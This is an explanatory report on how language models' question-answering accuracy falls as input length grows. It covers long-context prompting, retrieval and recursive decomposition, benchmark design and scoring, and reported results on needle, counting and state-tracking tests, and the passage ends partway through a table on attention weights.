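# How question-answering accuracy changes with input length under long-context prompting, retrieval and recursive decomposition

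## What does it mean to measure accuracy against input length?

Large language models are programs that read text and write a continuation of it. People often use them to answer questions about documents such as contracts, novels and company reports. Accuracy here is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It usually falls as the input gets longer, and researchers study the decline by testing the same model at a series of lengths. The results depend on the model, how it receives the text, what kind of question the researchers ask, how they make the text longer and how they mark the answers.

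### Tokens, context windows and attention

Models read text in tokens, units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. English runs to about 1.33 tokens per word, by the conversion that Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, use. At that rate *The Great Gatsby* comes to about 64,000 tokens, *Great Expectations* to about 245,000 and *War and Peace* to about 753,000. The AI company Anthropic puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages in its help article *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

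A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call (a single run from prompt to response), counting both the prompt and the response. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. In June 2023 the standard version of GPT-4 had a window of 8,000 tokens, and the research group Epoch AI found that the longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year from then until mid-2025. *Great Expectations* would now fit into a leading model's window three times over. Accuracy curves measure how well a model uses a text that fits, which is separate from how much text it can take in.

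Nearly all current models process text with an operation called attention. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token *i*, it compares that token's query with the keys of token *i* itself and of every earlier token *j*, turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and sums the values in proportion to the weights:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

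Here *d* is the number of entries in a query. Attention lets a pronoun on page 400 draw directly on a name from page 3. The model stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has read in a key-value (KV) cache and uses them to process each new token, so later tokens take more work than earlier ones. Reading 200,000 tokens takes about 20 billion comparisons, which the model repeats many times in parallel and in successive layers. Some models reduce this work. Gemma 4 31B, one of the models Belcak and colleagues ran, mixes layers that attend to only the last 1,024 tokens with layers that attend to all earlier tokens.

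### Five ways to put a long text to a model

Long-context prompting, or direct reading, puts the whole text and the question into one prompt. It is the simplest method, and it works only if the text fits the model's context window.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the text once for relevant passages and gives the model only those. In *LongBench v2*, for instance, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) cut each text into 512-token chunks and used a second, smaller model to rate each chunk's similarity to the question. They gave the language model the top-rated chunks in their original order, varying the number of chunks from 4 to 256.

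Iterative search lets the model search and read in several steps, each guided by what it has found. Belcak and colleagues stored each document as a file that the model could search with commands. One of their questions required translating a sentence from Kalamang using only a grammar of about a million characters. The model searched the grammar for one word of the sentence, then opened a 36-line passage around a match.

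Fixed splitting cuts the text into pieces by a preset rule, processes each piece and combines the results. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Oolong* that a system could find the most common category among thousands of short entries by labeling each entry in a separate call and counting the labels with ordinary code.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced the recursive language model (RLM), in which the model itself decides how to split up the text. The text is stored in a variable inside a programming environment, and the model initially receives little more than the text's length and opening characters. It then writes code that prints excerpts, cuts out slices and calls models on them, looping over the whole text if necessary. The model receives only a short prefix of any long printout. The run ends when the code sets a final answer.

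Iterative search and RLMs need a harness, a program that manages the model's context, tools and calls. The same model can score very differently with different harnesses.

### Three quantities that direct reading keeps equal

Input length is the number of tokens in the material that a question is about, whether or not the model reads all of it. Active context is the number of tokens the model receives in one call, and total tokens processed is the sum of the active context over all calls. When the model reads a 200,000-token text directly, the three numbers are practically the same. With RAG that passes on 16 chunks of 512 tokens, the input length is still 200,000, but the active context and the total both drop to about 8,000. Splitting the text into twenty fixed pieces reduces the active context to 10,000 but leaves the total at 200,000 or a little more, because the model still reads everything.

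Iterative search can even raise the total number of input tokens. Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases and papers. Direct reading took 272 million input tokens, or 170,000 per question. When the model instead searched the files with its active context capped at 48,000 tokens, it used about 290 million. Only 58 million of these were new. The model had already read the rest in an earlier step and carried them into the next, at a reduced price because of the KV cache. A cap of 16,000 tokens reduced the total to 171 million. To stay under each cap, the harness used compaction, which replaces a long working history with a short summary written by the model.

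A method said to "handle a million tokens" can therefore use a model that never receives more than 16,000 at once.

### Single-fact, multi-hop and aggregation questions

Suppose a retailer called Harrow has published three annual reports of about 65,000 tokens each, close to the median for the financial reports that Bai and colleagues collected. Harrow's three reports together make an input of roughly 200,000 tokens. Most of the text is short entries on individual shops, with 200 entries in each report.

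"What rent did Harrow pay for its Leeds warehouse in 2024?" is a single-fact question. One sentence in one report holds the answer.

Answering a multi-hop question requires a chain of several passages. For example, answering "How much does the buyer of the subsidiary that ran the Leeds warehouse still owe?" requires the subsidiary's name from the 2023 report, the buyer's name from the 2024 report, and the buyer's debt from the 2025 report. The question contains neither name, so a search for its words finds at most the first passage.

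"In how many shop entries does management blame falling sales on a new competitor?" is an aggregation question, and answering it requires most of the text. The entries word this complaint in dozens of ways, and a model has to find all 600, judge each one and keep count. Bertsch and colleagues choose judgements that are easy individually, so that mistakes come from handling hundreds of them together.

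The types of question differ in how much work a fourth report adds. The rent is still in one sentence and the debt still takes three passages, but the count now covers 800 entries. Zhang and colleagues classify tasks this way, by whether the work stays constant or grows with the input, and they add a harder case in which it grows with the square of the input length. For example, finding which pairs of shops gave the same reason for their losses would mean considering about 180,000 pairs in three reports and about 320,000 in four. A claim that a model "works up to 200,000 tokens" therefore means little unless it specifies the type of question.

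### Making the text longer

Padding keeps the question and its evidence fixed and adds irrelevant text until the input reaches a target length. *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard by Mai and Attia, used two sets of questions built this way, in which the length setting controls how many extra passages surround the ones that contain the answer. The question is the same at 8,000 tokens as at 128,000, so a lower score cannot come from a harder question.

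Padding can also affect accuracy. Extra passages from the same collection include distractors, which resemble the evidence but do not answer the question. Longer inputs contain more of them, so the curve reflects both length and distractors. Unrelated padding, such as the pages of a novel around a few planted facts, contains fewer distractors but makes the evidence stand out, and Bertsch and colleagues object that real documents seldom look like that. Padding does not suit aggregation questions, because the natural way to lengthen their input is to add more entries to count. Bertsch and colleagues did this for lengths from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and on such a curve the amount of work grows with the amount of text.

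The alternative is to collect documents that are long by nature. Bai and colleagues asked people to upload files they had read or used, from 8,000 to 2 million words long, and to write multiple-choice questions about them. The texts are realistic, but each length has its own documents and questions. Logs of conversations between AI agents had a median of 13,000 words and code repositories 167,000, so comparing short with long inputs partly means comparing conversation logs with code. Human experts answered 47.2% of questions correctly on texts under 32,000 words, 59.1% on those from 32,000 to 128,000 and 53.7% on longer ones. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 62.6%, 53.5% and 58.1% on the same ranges. Its higher score past 128,000 words doesn't show that it handles longer texts better, because the documents and questions also differ. Bai and colleagues advise comparing different models within one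 range. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) likewise notes that real documents don't separate length from difficulty.

Real documents also turn up in training data, so a model may be able to answer questions about them from memory. Without any document, GPT-4o answered 33.1% of Bai and colleagues' questions correctly, and 40.0% of those about a single document, compared with 25% for random guessing. One of the benchmarks Mai and Attia used counters this by replacing the names of the main characters in its novels.

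Shortening a long text allows a comparison using the same document and question, but the results can mislead if the cuts remove evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested two ways of cutting texts to a quarter of their length, using texts in which a few planted facts determine the answer. Removing the middle, a common method, lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 92% to 31%. Removing only filler and keeping every planted fact left it at 95%, compared with 93% on the full text, and raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 33% to 43%. All the planted facts survived removal of the middle in fewer than 1% of cases, so the drop reflected lost evidence rather than shorter input. The texts had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to 200,000 tokens, but the risk of mistaking lost evidence for an effect of length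 does. Removing only filler also requires knowing in advance which sentences matter, which researchers rarely do with real documents.

### Marking the answers

Exact match accepts an answer only if it agrees with the reference. This suits names, dates and labels but is harsh on counts, so Bertsch and colleagues give a count partial credit equal to 0.75 raised to the power of the absolute error. On a length curve, this scoring can show a decline even when the relative error stays the same, because longer inputs can have larger true counts. If the true count in one Harrow report is 40 and the model answers 38, it earns 0.56. If the true count over three reports is 120 and the model is again 5% short, at 114, it earns 0.18.

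Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can score well above zero by guessing. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, and *GraphNIAH* (2026) shows by derivation that this holds however the correct answers are distributed. Guessing makes a loss of accuracy look smaller. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 55%, and one that knows 20% scores 40%, so a 15-point fall can mean that the model knows half as many answers as before.

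When the answer is a list, researchers often report recall, the share of the correct items that the model names. Suppose the correct list has 40 Harrow shops and the model names 60 shops, 36 of them correct. Recall is 90%, since it ignores the 24 wrong names. Precision, the share of named items that are correct, is 60%. Zhang and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the two and is 72% here. A stricter measure counts only perfect lists. On one test of finding 32 marked numbers in a text, Belcak and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, reading the text directly, had a mean score of 98.5% but gave a perfect answer in only 65.1% of cases.

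Grading free-form answers requires recognizing that "£3 million" and "three million pounds" mean the same thing. Researchers often have another language model compare each answer with a reference. Belcak and colleagues did this for a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. Bai and colleagues avoided such judges because they cost money and can introduce biases.

Accuracy also depends on whether unanswered questions count as wrong. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests at 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the aggregation questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. Counting unanswered questions as wrong puts GPT-5 ahead, with about 37% against 17% for GPT-5.2.

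The same difficulty is worse for inputs that exceed the context window, and there is no standard rule for handling them. Mai and Attia left out everything above 128,000 tokens, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves longer inputs untested. Bai and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that was too long, which risks deleting the evidence, as Arjmandi documented. Zhang and colleagues report a score of zero for GPT-5 on collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, which exceed its window of 272,000 tokens. That score shows only that the text did not fit, and it makes any method that can run on such a collection look impressive.

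## How much accuracy do models lose when the whole text is in the prompt?

When the whole text is in the prompt, models can lose almost no accuracy or nearly all of it, depending largely on the type of question. Leading models now find a stated fact in a text of 500,000 tokens almost every time. When the answer depends on following a long series of changes through the text, the accuracy of similarly strong models falls to the level of guessing at 64,000 tokens or fewer. Losses on counting questions, and on questions about real reports, court cases and code, fall between these extremes.

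Most of the recent figures come from a few groups. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2026. *LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected questions about law, finance, computer games and code. The scores for Anthropic's models on GraphWalks, a test of following links through a long list, come from the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as reported by the website Agentpedia.

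| Test | What the model has to do | Length of the texts | Direct-reading result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, retrieval tasks | Find planted facts | Adjustable | Leading models close to the maximum at 512,000 tokens | Yen and colleagues |
| OpenAI-MRCR | Repeat one particular reply from a long conversation | Adjustable | gpt-oss-120b: 75.1% at 8,000 tokens, 31.7% at 64,000 | Yen and colleagues |
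| GraphWalks | Follow links through a long list | Up to 1 million tokens | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1% at 256,000 tokens, 79.4% at 1 million | Agentpedia |
| LongBench v2 | Answer multiple-choice questions about real documents | 8,000 to 2 million words | o1-preview: 62.6% under 32,000 words, 58.1% over 128,000 | Bai and colleagues |
| LooGLE v2 | Combine evidence from across real documents | 16,000 to 2 million tokens | Best of ten models: 59.2% | He and colleagues |
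| OOLONG | Count or compare thousands of entries | 1,000 to 4 million tokens | GPT-5: about 37% at 256,000 tokens | Bertsch and colleagues |
| StateBench | Give the final values after a list of changes | Up to about 980,000 tokens | Four leading models reduced to guessing on the two harder types by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens | *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* |

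The newest models in the table are the four tested on StateBench: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results don't cover the strongest models now on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, which may well lose less accuracy.

### Finding a stated fact

Researchers first measured the loss by hiding one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asking the model about it. Greg Kamradt ran one of the earliest needle tests on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Both were released in November 2023, and they were the first models with windows of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens respectively. Both did worse as the text grew, especially when the needle was near the middle (Lee 2025, *Context rot*). Claude 3 did much better four months later.

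Near-perfect scores on the usual needle test have since become normal, but Chroma's *Context Rot* points out that this test mostly requires matching words between the question and the text. Models did much worse when the needle was worded differently from the question. According to Lee, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% on short prompts to 70% at 32,000 tokens.

RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) extended the needle test to 13 tasks, which Mai and Attia sort into retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. It also introduced effective context length, which *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) describes as the longest input at which a model's accuracy stays above a fixed threshold. For many models of the time, this length was well short of the advertised window.

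Yen and colleagues built their recall score from three of RULER's retrieval tasks and a similar lookup task from another test, HELMET. These tasks are harder than Kamradt's because the text contains many entries of the same form, and the model has to pick out the right one or list every value that belongs to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored close to the maximum at 512,000 tokens. Yen and colleagues counted length with the tokenizer of Llama 3, an older model from Meta, and many of the commercial models split the same text into more than 600,000 tokens. Harrow's three annual reports are much shorter, at 200,000 tokens, so a leading model should lose little or no accuracy on a question about the rent of its Leeds warehouse.

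Some small open-weight models, which anyone can download, now do nearly as well at shorter lengths. Qwen3.5-9B scored 95.5% on the recall tasks at 8,000 tokens and 92.2% at 128,000. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, fell from 99.5% to 97.3% at 64,000 tokens and 72.5% at 128,000.

### The length at which accuracy falls to 80%

Epoch AI used scores on two long-context tests to estimate the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80%. The estimates run to June 2025.

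| Model | Release | Context window | Estimated 80% length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

The size of a model's context window was a poor guide to how much text it could handle accurately. Llama 4 Scout had the longest window in Epoch AI's data but one of the shortest 80% lengths (the longest input at which a model stays 80% accurate), while o3 kept 80% accuracy over more than half of a much smaller window. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the longest estimated 80% length rose about 130-fold. Epoch AI estimates the rise for top models as a group at more than 250-fold.

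The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Epoch AI lists two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same version date, 25 March 2025, but with 80% lengths of about 122,500 and 13,600 tokens. Large swings like this are likely when accuracy declines slowly. If a model loses one percentage point with each doubling of the input, a score three points higher makes the 80% length eight times longer. The lowest estimates make little literal sense. Epoch AI gives Gemini 1.5 Flash an 80% length of 76 tokens, presumably by extending a fitted curve far below the lengths anyone tested.

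Reasoning before answering seems to have helped. Epoch AI lists several models twice, once with a label that appears to mean the model could use up to 8,000 tokens for reasoning. With that allowance, the 80% length of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from about 2,600 tokens to 13,500, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 18,400 to 142,000. Reasoning has been less useful on harder questions.

### Real documents and counting

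Harrow's reports are more like the texts in LongBench v2, LooGLE v2 and Loong than like a novel with a planted sentence. Belcak and colleagues took their questions from Loong when they compared direct reading with search. The LooGLE v2 paper by He and colleagues lists an average input of about 250,000 tokens for Loong, 240,000 for LongBench v2 and 250,000 for LooGLE v2. These averages are about the length of a text of several hundred pages, and all three tests mostly require combining evidence from different places.

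He and colleagues wrote ten kinds of task, using documents from 2024 and later where they could so that models were less likely to know the answers from training. In the legal tasks, the model had to choose the right statute or precedent to fill each blanked-out citation in American court documents. The financial tasks used 180 annual reports, and the model had to find several figures, combine them with a given formula, and compare the results between years or companies. In the game tasks, it had to work out rules, layouts or players' habits from a log of moves. In the code tasks, it had to trace which functions call which across files. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true one.

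The best of the ten models He and colleagues tested scored 59.2% overall. The ten included GPT-4.1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all now more than a year old. The score combines errors from handling long text with errors from missing text, because He and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that did not fit a model's window. Some windows were only 32,000 tokens, so a model with one would have received about an eighth of a 250,000-token text. Arjmandi's truncation experiments show how much evidence such cuts can remove.

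In HELM Long Context, Mai and Attia tested ten models with context windows of at least 300,000 tokens, so every input fit. The paper limits inputs to 128,000 tokens but counts them by splitting the text at spaces, so the limit is effectively 128,000 words, or about 170,000 model tokens at 1.33 tokens per word. Both padded question sets, taken from RULER, were built at that one length. Their scores can therefore be used to rank models at about 170,000 tokens, but not to measure how much accuracy each model lost as the input grew. Each of the benchmark's five tasks also has only 100 questions. At a true accuracy of 50%, chance alone would move a score on 100 questions up or down by about five points, so small differences between models mean little.

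Counting is harder still. GPT-5 scored about 37% on Bertsch and colleagues' OOLONG questions at 256,000 tokens. At the same length, looking up a single fact, such as a rent, would have been close to trivial for the leading models of 2026.

Company archives can be far longer than any of these texts. *CorporateBench* (Labutov, 2026) uses generated documents from four imaginary firms with between 12 and 10,000 employees. The largest collection has more than 230,000 documents. Five models did worse and worse as the input approached the size of a real company's communications. No current context window can hold a collection that large, and direct reading becomes impossible well before that size.

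### Following links and telling similar requests apart

Two tests require more of the text than finding a single fact does, but not all of it. In one of them, GraphWalks, the prompt contains a long list of links between the nodes of a network. Some questions ask for the "parents" of a node, meaning all the nodes that link to it. Others require a breadth-first search (BFS), in which the model starts at one node, finds every node it links to, then every node those link to, and so on for a set number of steps. *Trace as State* (2026) describes the task as maintaining the state of a graph over a long list of its links.

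In OpenAI-MRCR, the prompt is a long invented conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model has to reproduce a particular response, such as the second tapir poem, with a given string of characters in front. Mai and Attia explain that an answer without the string scores zero, and that a program scores any other answer by how closely it matches the original poem. All the tapir poems match the words of the request equally well, so the model has to track the order in which they appeared.

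Yen and colleagues ran both tests and the recall tasks on open-weight models at five input lengths. The table gives scores in percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model and test | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, recall | 88.2 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 52.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GraphWalks | 75.8 | 67.1 | 61.2 | 44.8 | 24.1 |
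| gpt-oss-120b, MRCR | 75.1 | 54.4 | 43.1 | 31.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, recall | 95.5 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GraphWalks | 77.7 | 74.4 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 73.0 |

How much accuracy a model loses as the input grows depends on both the test and the model. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b lost about 5 points on recall, 31 on GraphWalks and 43 on MRCR. Qwen3.5-9B started at about the same level as gpt-oss-120b on GraphWalks but lost less than 5 points up to 128,000 tokens.

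The last column probably makes gpt-oss-120b look worse than it is. Yen and colleagues gave reasoning models an extra 16,000 tokens to think before answering, and they warn that this reasoning plus a 128,000-token input can exceed a model's context window. Some results at that length are plainly artifacts. Four older Qwen3 models scored exactly 0.0 on recall and 29.0 on GraphWalks, most likely because they returned nothing and an empty answer is correct for 29% of the GraphWalks questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored zero on MRCR at every length, even 8,000 tokens, perhaps because it left out the required string. The table therefore omits that row.

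The best figures for leading models at still greater lengths come from Anthropic's system card, as reported by Agentpedia. On the BFS questions, Claude Mythos 5's F1 score fell from 91.1% at 256,000 tokens to 79.4% at 1 million, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9% to 68.1%. On average, Mythos 5 lost roughly 6 points per doubling of length and Opus 4.8 roughly 9. If the decline is steady, Mythos 5 would score about 90% at 300,000 tokens and Opus 4.8 about 84%, but two lengths are too few to tell whether it is.

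On the parents questions at 1 million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 83.3%. Finding a node's parents means scanning the whole list once for one name. At the same length, Mythos 5 scored about 80% on multi-step searches. At 300,000 tokens, models can find planted facts almost perfectly, and the strongest of these models can also collect nearly every mention of one name. Accuracy on multi-step searches is slightly lower.

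### Keeping track of changes

Leading models have made much less progress on texts that describe a changing situation. Ai2's *StateBench* (2026), which announced the test, gives the example of a mystery novel in which the sentence "John gave Mary the knife" appears just before a murder. To follow the plot, a reader has to know who has the knife at that moment. Harrow's reports might likewise record shops moving between regions and managers swapping posts, and the answer to who runs the Leeds shop now would depend on all of those changes.

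A StateBench problem lists updates to between two and sixteen variables, and the model has to give each variable's final value. The updates come in four types of increasing difficulty.

| Type of update | Example | What determines the answer | Four leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value ("r-trivial") | Alice is in the attic and never leaves | Any mention of Alice | Strong |
| Overwritten value ("aperiodic") | Alice moves to the canteen | The last mention of Alice | Strong |
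| Running total ("soluble") | Add 5 to the number in box A | Every change since box A was last set | Guessing by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Swap ("general finite") | Alice and Carol trade rooms | Every swap that affects the people in question, in order | Guessing by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

Missing a single swap can make several answers wrong. For example, Alice starts in the attic, Bob in the basement and Carol in the canteen. Alice and Bob trade rooms, and then Bob and Carol do. Alice ends up in the basement, Bob in the canteen and Carol in the attic. A reader who misses the first swap puts Alice in the attic and Carol in the basement, getting two of the three answers wrong.

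StateBench provides unusually good evidence that the type of question matters. It starts with generated problems that contain swaps, then makes easier versions by replacing each swap with a running total, an overwritten value or a repeated fixed value. All four versions have the same number of variables, the same number of distinct values and updates in the same positions. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash answer the overwriting version well but fail on the swaps, so length alone can't explain the failures. The models fail on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, which are short by current standards and contain between a few hundred and a few thousand updates, with at most sixteen values to remember.

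The researchers also measured sensitivity, the share of steps at which a changed value could alter the final answer. The median was 0.08 for the two easier types and about 0.75 for the two harder ones, so a model can ignore most of the text in an overwriting problem and still be right, but little of the text in a swapping problem. They applied the same measure to CruxEval, a set of short Python functions with known outputs, to see whether real material is similar. Many functions had very low sensitivity and many had very high sensitivity. Some questions about code therefore resemble the problems that models fail, although the CruxEval functions are far shorter than a code repository.

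Accuracy also depends on how the problem is worded. The researchers wrote each problem in six styles, including lines of code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms, and magic numbers hidden in an essay, the style RULER uses. Small open-weight models scored near the ceiling on fixed values in RULER's style, but little better than chance when the same updates appeared as spreadsheet instructions. The researchers report each open-weight model's best score over the six styles, which is generous. Even so, two versions of Ai2's own 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 reached only about 90% on overwritten values and scored no better than chance on swaps at every length.

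Training models for this task helped in some cases. The researchers trained small models of 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Standard attention-based models learned the fixed and overwritten values, and the better of two versions stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. They never fully learned swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on. Models built on Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that carries a fixed-size record forward instead of looking back at every earlier token, handled everything except swaps perfectly at all lengths. On swaps, the best of them also stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length.

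Yen and colleagues reached a similar result with different puzzles. In one, each of 100 tables has five cups, three of which hide a ball. The prompt lists thousands of swaps, and the model has to say where the balls on one table ended up. In another, coins move in and out of piles, and in a third, traders place and cancel orders in a market. At 512,000 tokens, the five commercial models that had nearly perfect recall often did no better than simple guesses such as "the piles have not changed". Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, so the results show only what a model can do by reading. A short program would track the cups without error.

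How accuracy falls with length also depends on the kind of update. In the coin puzzle, Yen and colleagues raised the share of updates that swap two piles from 10% to 90%, leaving fewer that simply add or subtract coins. This lowered scores by as much as half at shorter lengths. The gap closed by 128,000 tokens because scores on the easier version fell, and both versions ended at around 60%, below the score from guessing 'no change'.

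Open-weight models that reason before answering often did worse than the base models they were trained from. Some reached their token limit before they could answer. One Qwen model was working through the cup swaps one at a time and had reached number 817, on table 58, when it hit the limit. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 mostly did not. More reasoning might still help, since even 32,000 tokens are too few to write out every swap in a 128,000-token prompt. But the results show that models don't reliably use the shorter method of skipping the other 99 tables and writing down only the swaps on the table in question.

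Yen and colleagues also included questions for which a longer text gives the model more evidence, so accuracy should rise with length. For example, a model might read a chess player's past games and predict the next move, or read a history of rock-paper-scissors games and estimate what each player will do. Some strong models did become more accurate at first, but then their accuracy fell. Across all the puzzles and prediction tasks, scores dropped by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while recall scores stayed nearly level.

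## Why does accuracy fall when the answer is still in the prompt?

Accuracy can fall because longer texts usually contain more distractors, and passages that resemble the answer but don't contain it distract a model far more than unrelated text does. Models also find evidence less reliably when it shares no words with the question, and they may have had too little training in connecting passages that are far apart. Researchers disagree about whether length alone lowers accuracy. It appears to hurt reasoning in small models, but the leading models of 2026 look up stated facts almost as accurately in long texts as in short ones.

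### Position in the text

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and its position in the list varied. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when that passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. Answering from memory, with no passages, it scored 56.1%, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle of its prompt.

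One possible cause is reading order. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so when the question comes last, the model processes the whole text without it. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving models lists of up to 300 pairs of random strings and asking for the value paired with a given key. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored as low as 45.6% when the key came only after the list, but 100% when the key also came before it. The same change made little difference to accuracy on the Wikipedia questions, so reading order can't be the whole explanation.

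These inputs were short by current standards, at about 3,000 tokens for 20 passages and 15,000 for 300 pairs, and later tests found other patterns. *HELMET* (2024) placed the evidence at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the evidence was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, ran needle tests on 18 models for its *Context Rot* report and found no notable difference among 11 needle positions. A dip in the middle therefore depends on the model and task, and it can't explain the losses in Chroma's tests.

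### Wording that does not match the question

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) minimizes the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence, which make the usual needle test easy. One hidden sentence says that the character Yuki lives next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. According to Lee, accuracy fell between short prompts and 32,000-token prompts from 88% to 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 94% to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 82% to 22% for Llama 4 Scout. Accuracy fell more on questions about the state of Saxony, which require one more step.

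The high scores on short prompts show that the models had learned where the opera house was. Chroma objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge, so the test combines two difficulties. Chroma's own experiment varied only the wording. For each of two questions, the researchers wrote eight needles that all answered it but resembled it to different degrees, as scored by five text-similarity models. The better models did well on all the needles in short prompts. As the prompts grew, accuracy fell faster for the needles that resembled the question less. The needles can't have been too hard in themselves, because each question and needle stayed the same at every length.

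A small model lost more accuracy on long inputs when the question shared few words with the passage that answered it. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa, which keeps this overlap low, but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on a RULER question-answering task. Using the question to adjust how the model encodes each token's position raised its NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%, about half of the 56.5% it reached with the same method at 4,000.

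Company documents often have this problem. If Harrow's 2024 report gives the rent for "the Holbeck depot" and never mentions Leeds, answering a question about the Leeds warehouse requires background knowledge that Holbeck is a district of Leeds.

### Distractors and the surrounding text

Harrow's 2023 and 2025 reports also give rents for the Leeds warehouse. Both figures are distractors for a question about the 2024 rent, and each additional report adds another.

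Chroma tested distractors of this kind. One question was about the best writing advice the user had received from a college classmate, and the distractors included advice from a college professor and the worst advice from a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the drop was larger in longer prompts. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. When they failed, Claude models more often declined to answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

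Accuracy also depended on how the rest of the text was arranged. Chroma's researchers compared original essays with versions whose sentences they had shuffled. On average, the 18 models did better on the shuffled text, although the researchers had expected a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. They don't know why this happened, but it suggests that natural documents are harder to search than the jumbled filler of many needle tests.

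Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how accuracy falls as the share of distractors grows. They kept the input at a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens and varied the share of "hard" distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question that did not contain the answer. The rest of the filler was either random Wikipedia passages or repetitions of a few sentences such as "The grass is green." Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from zero to 10%, and much more slowly after that. For Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, the first 10% accounted for 58% of the total loss.

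### How attention spreads over a longer text

Anthropic's engineers, in a blog post that Lee quotes, write that models have an "attention budget" which every new token depletes. The idea follows from the attention formula, in which the weights have to add up to one. Suppose a relevant token scores *s* points above each of *N* other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

$$w=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+N}$$

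| Lead of the relevant token (*s*) | *N* = 10,000 | *N* = 100,000 | *N* = 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

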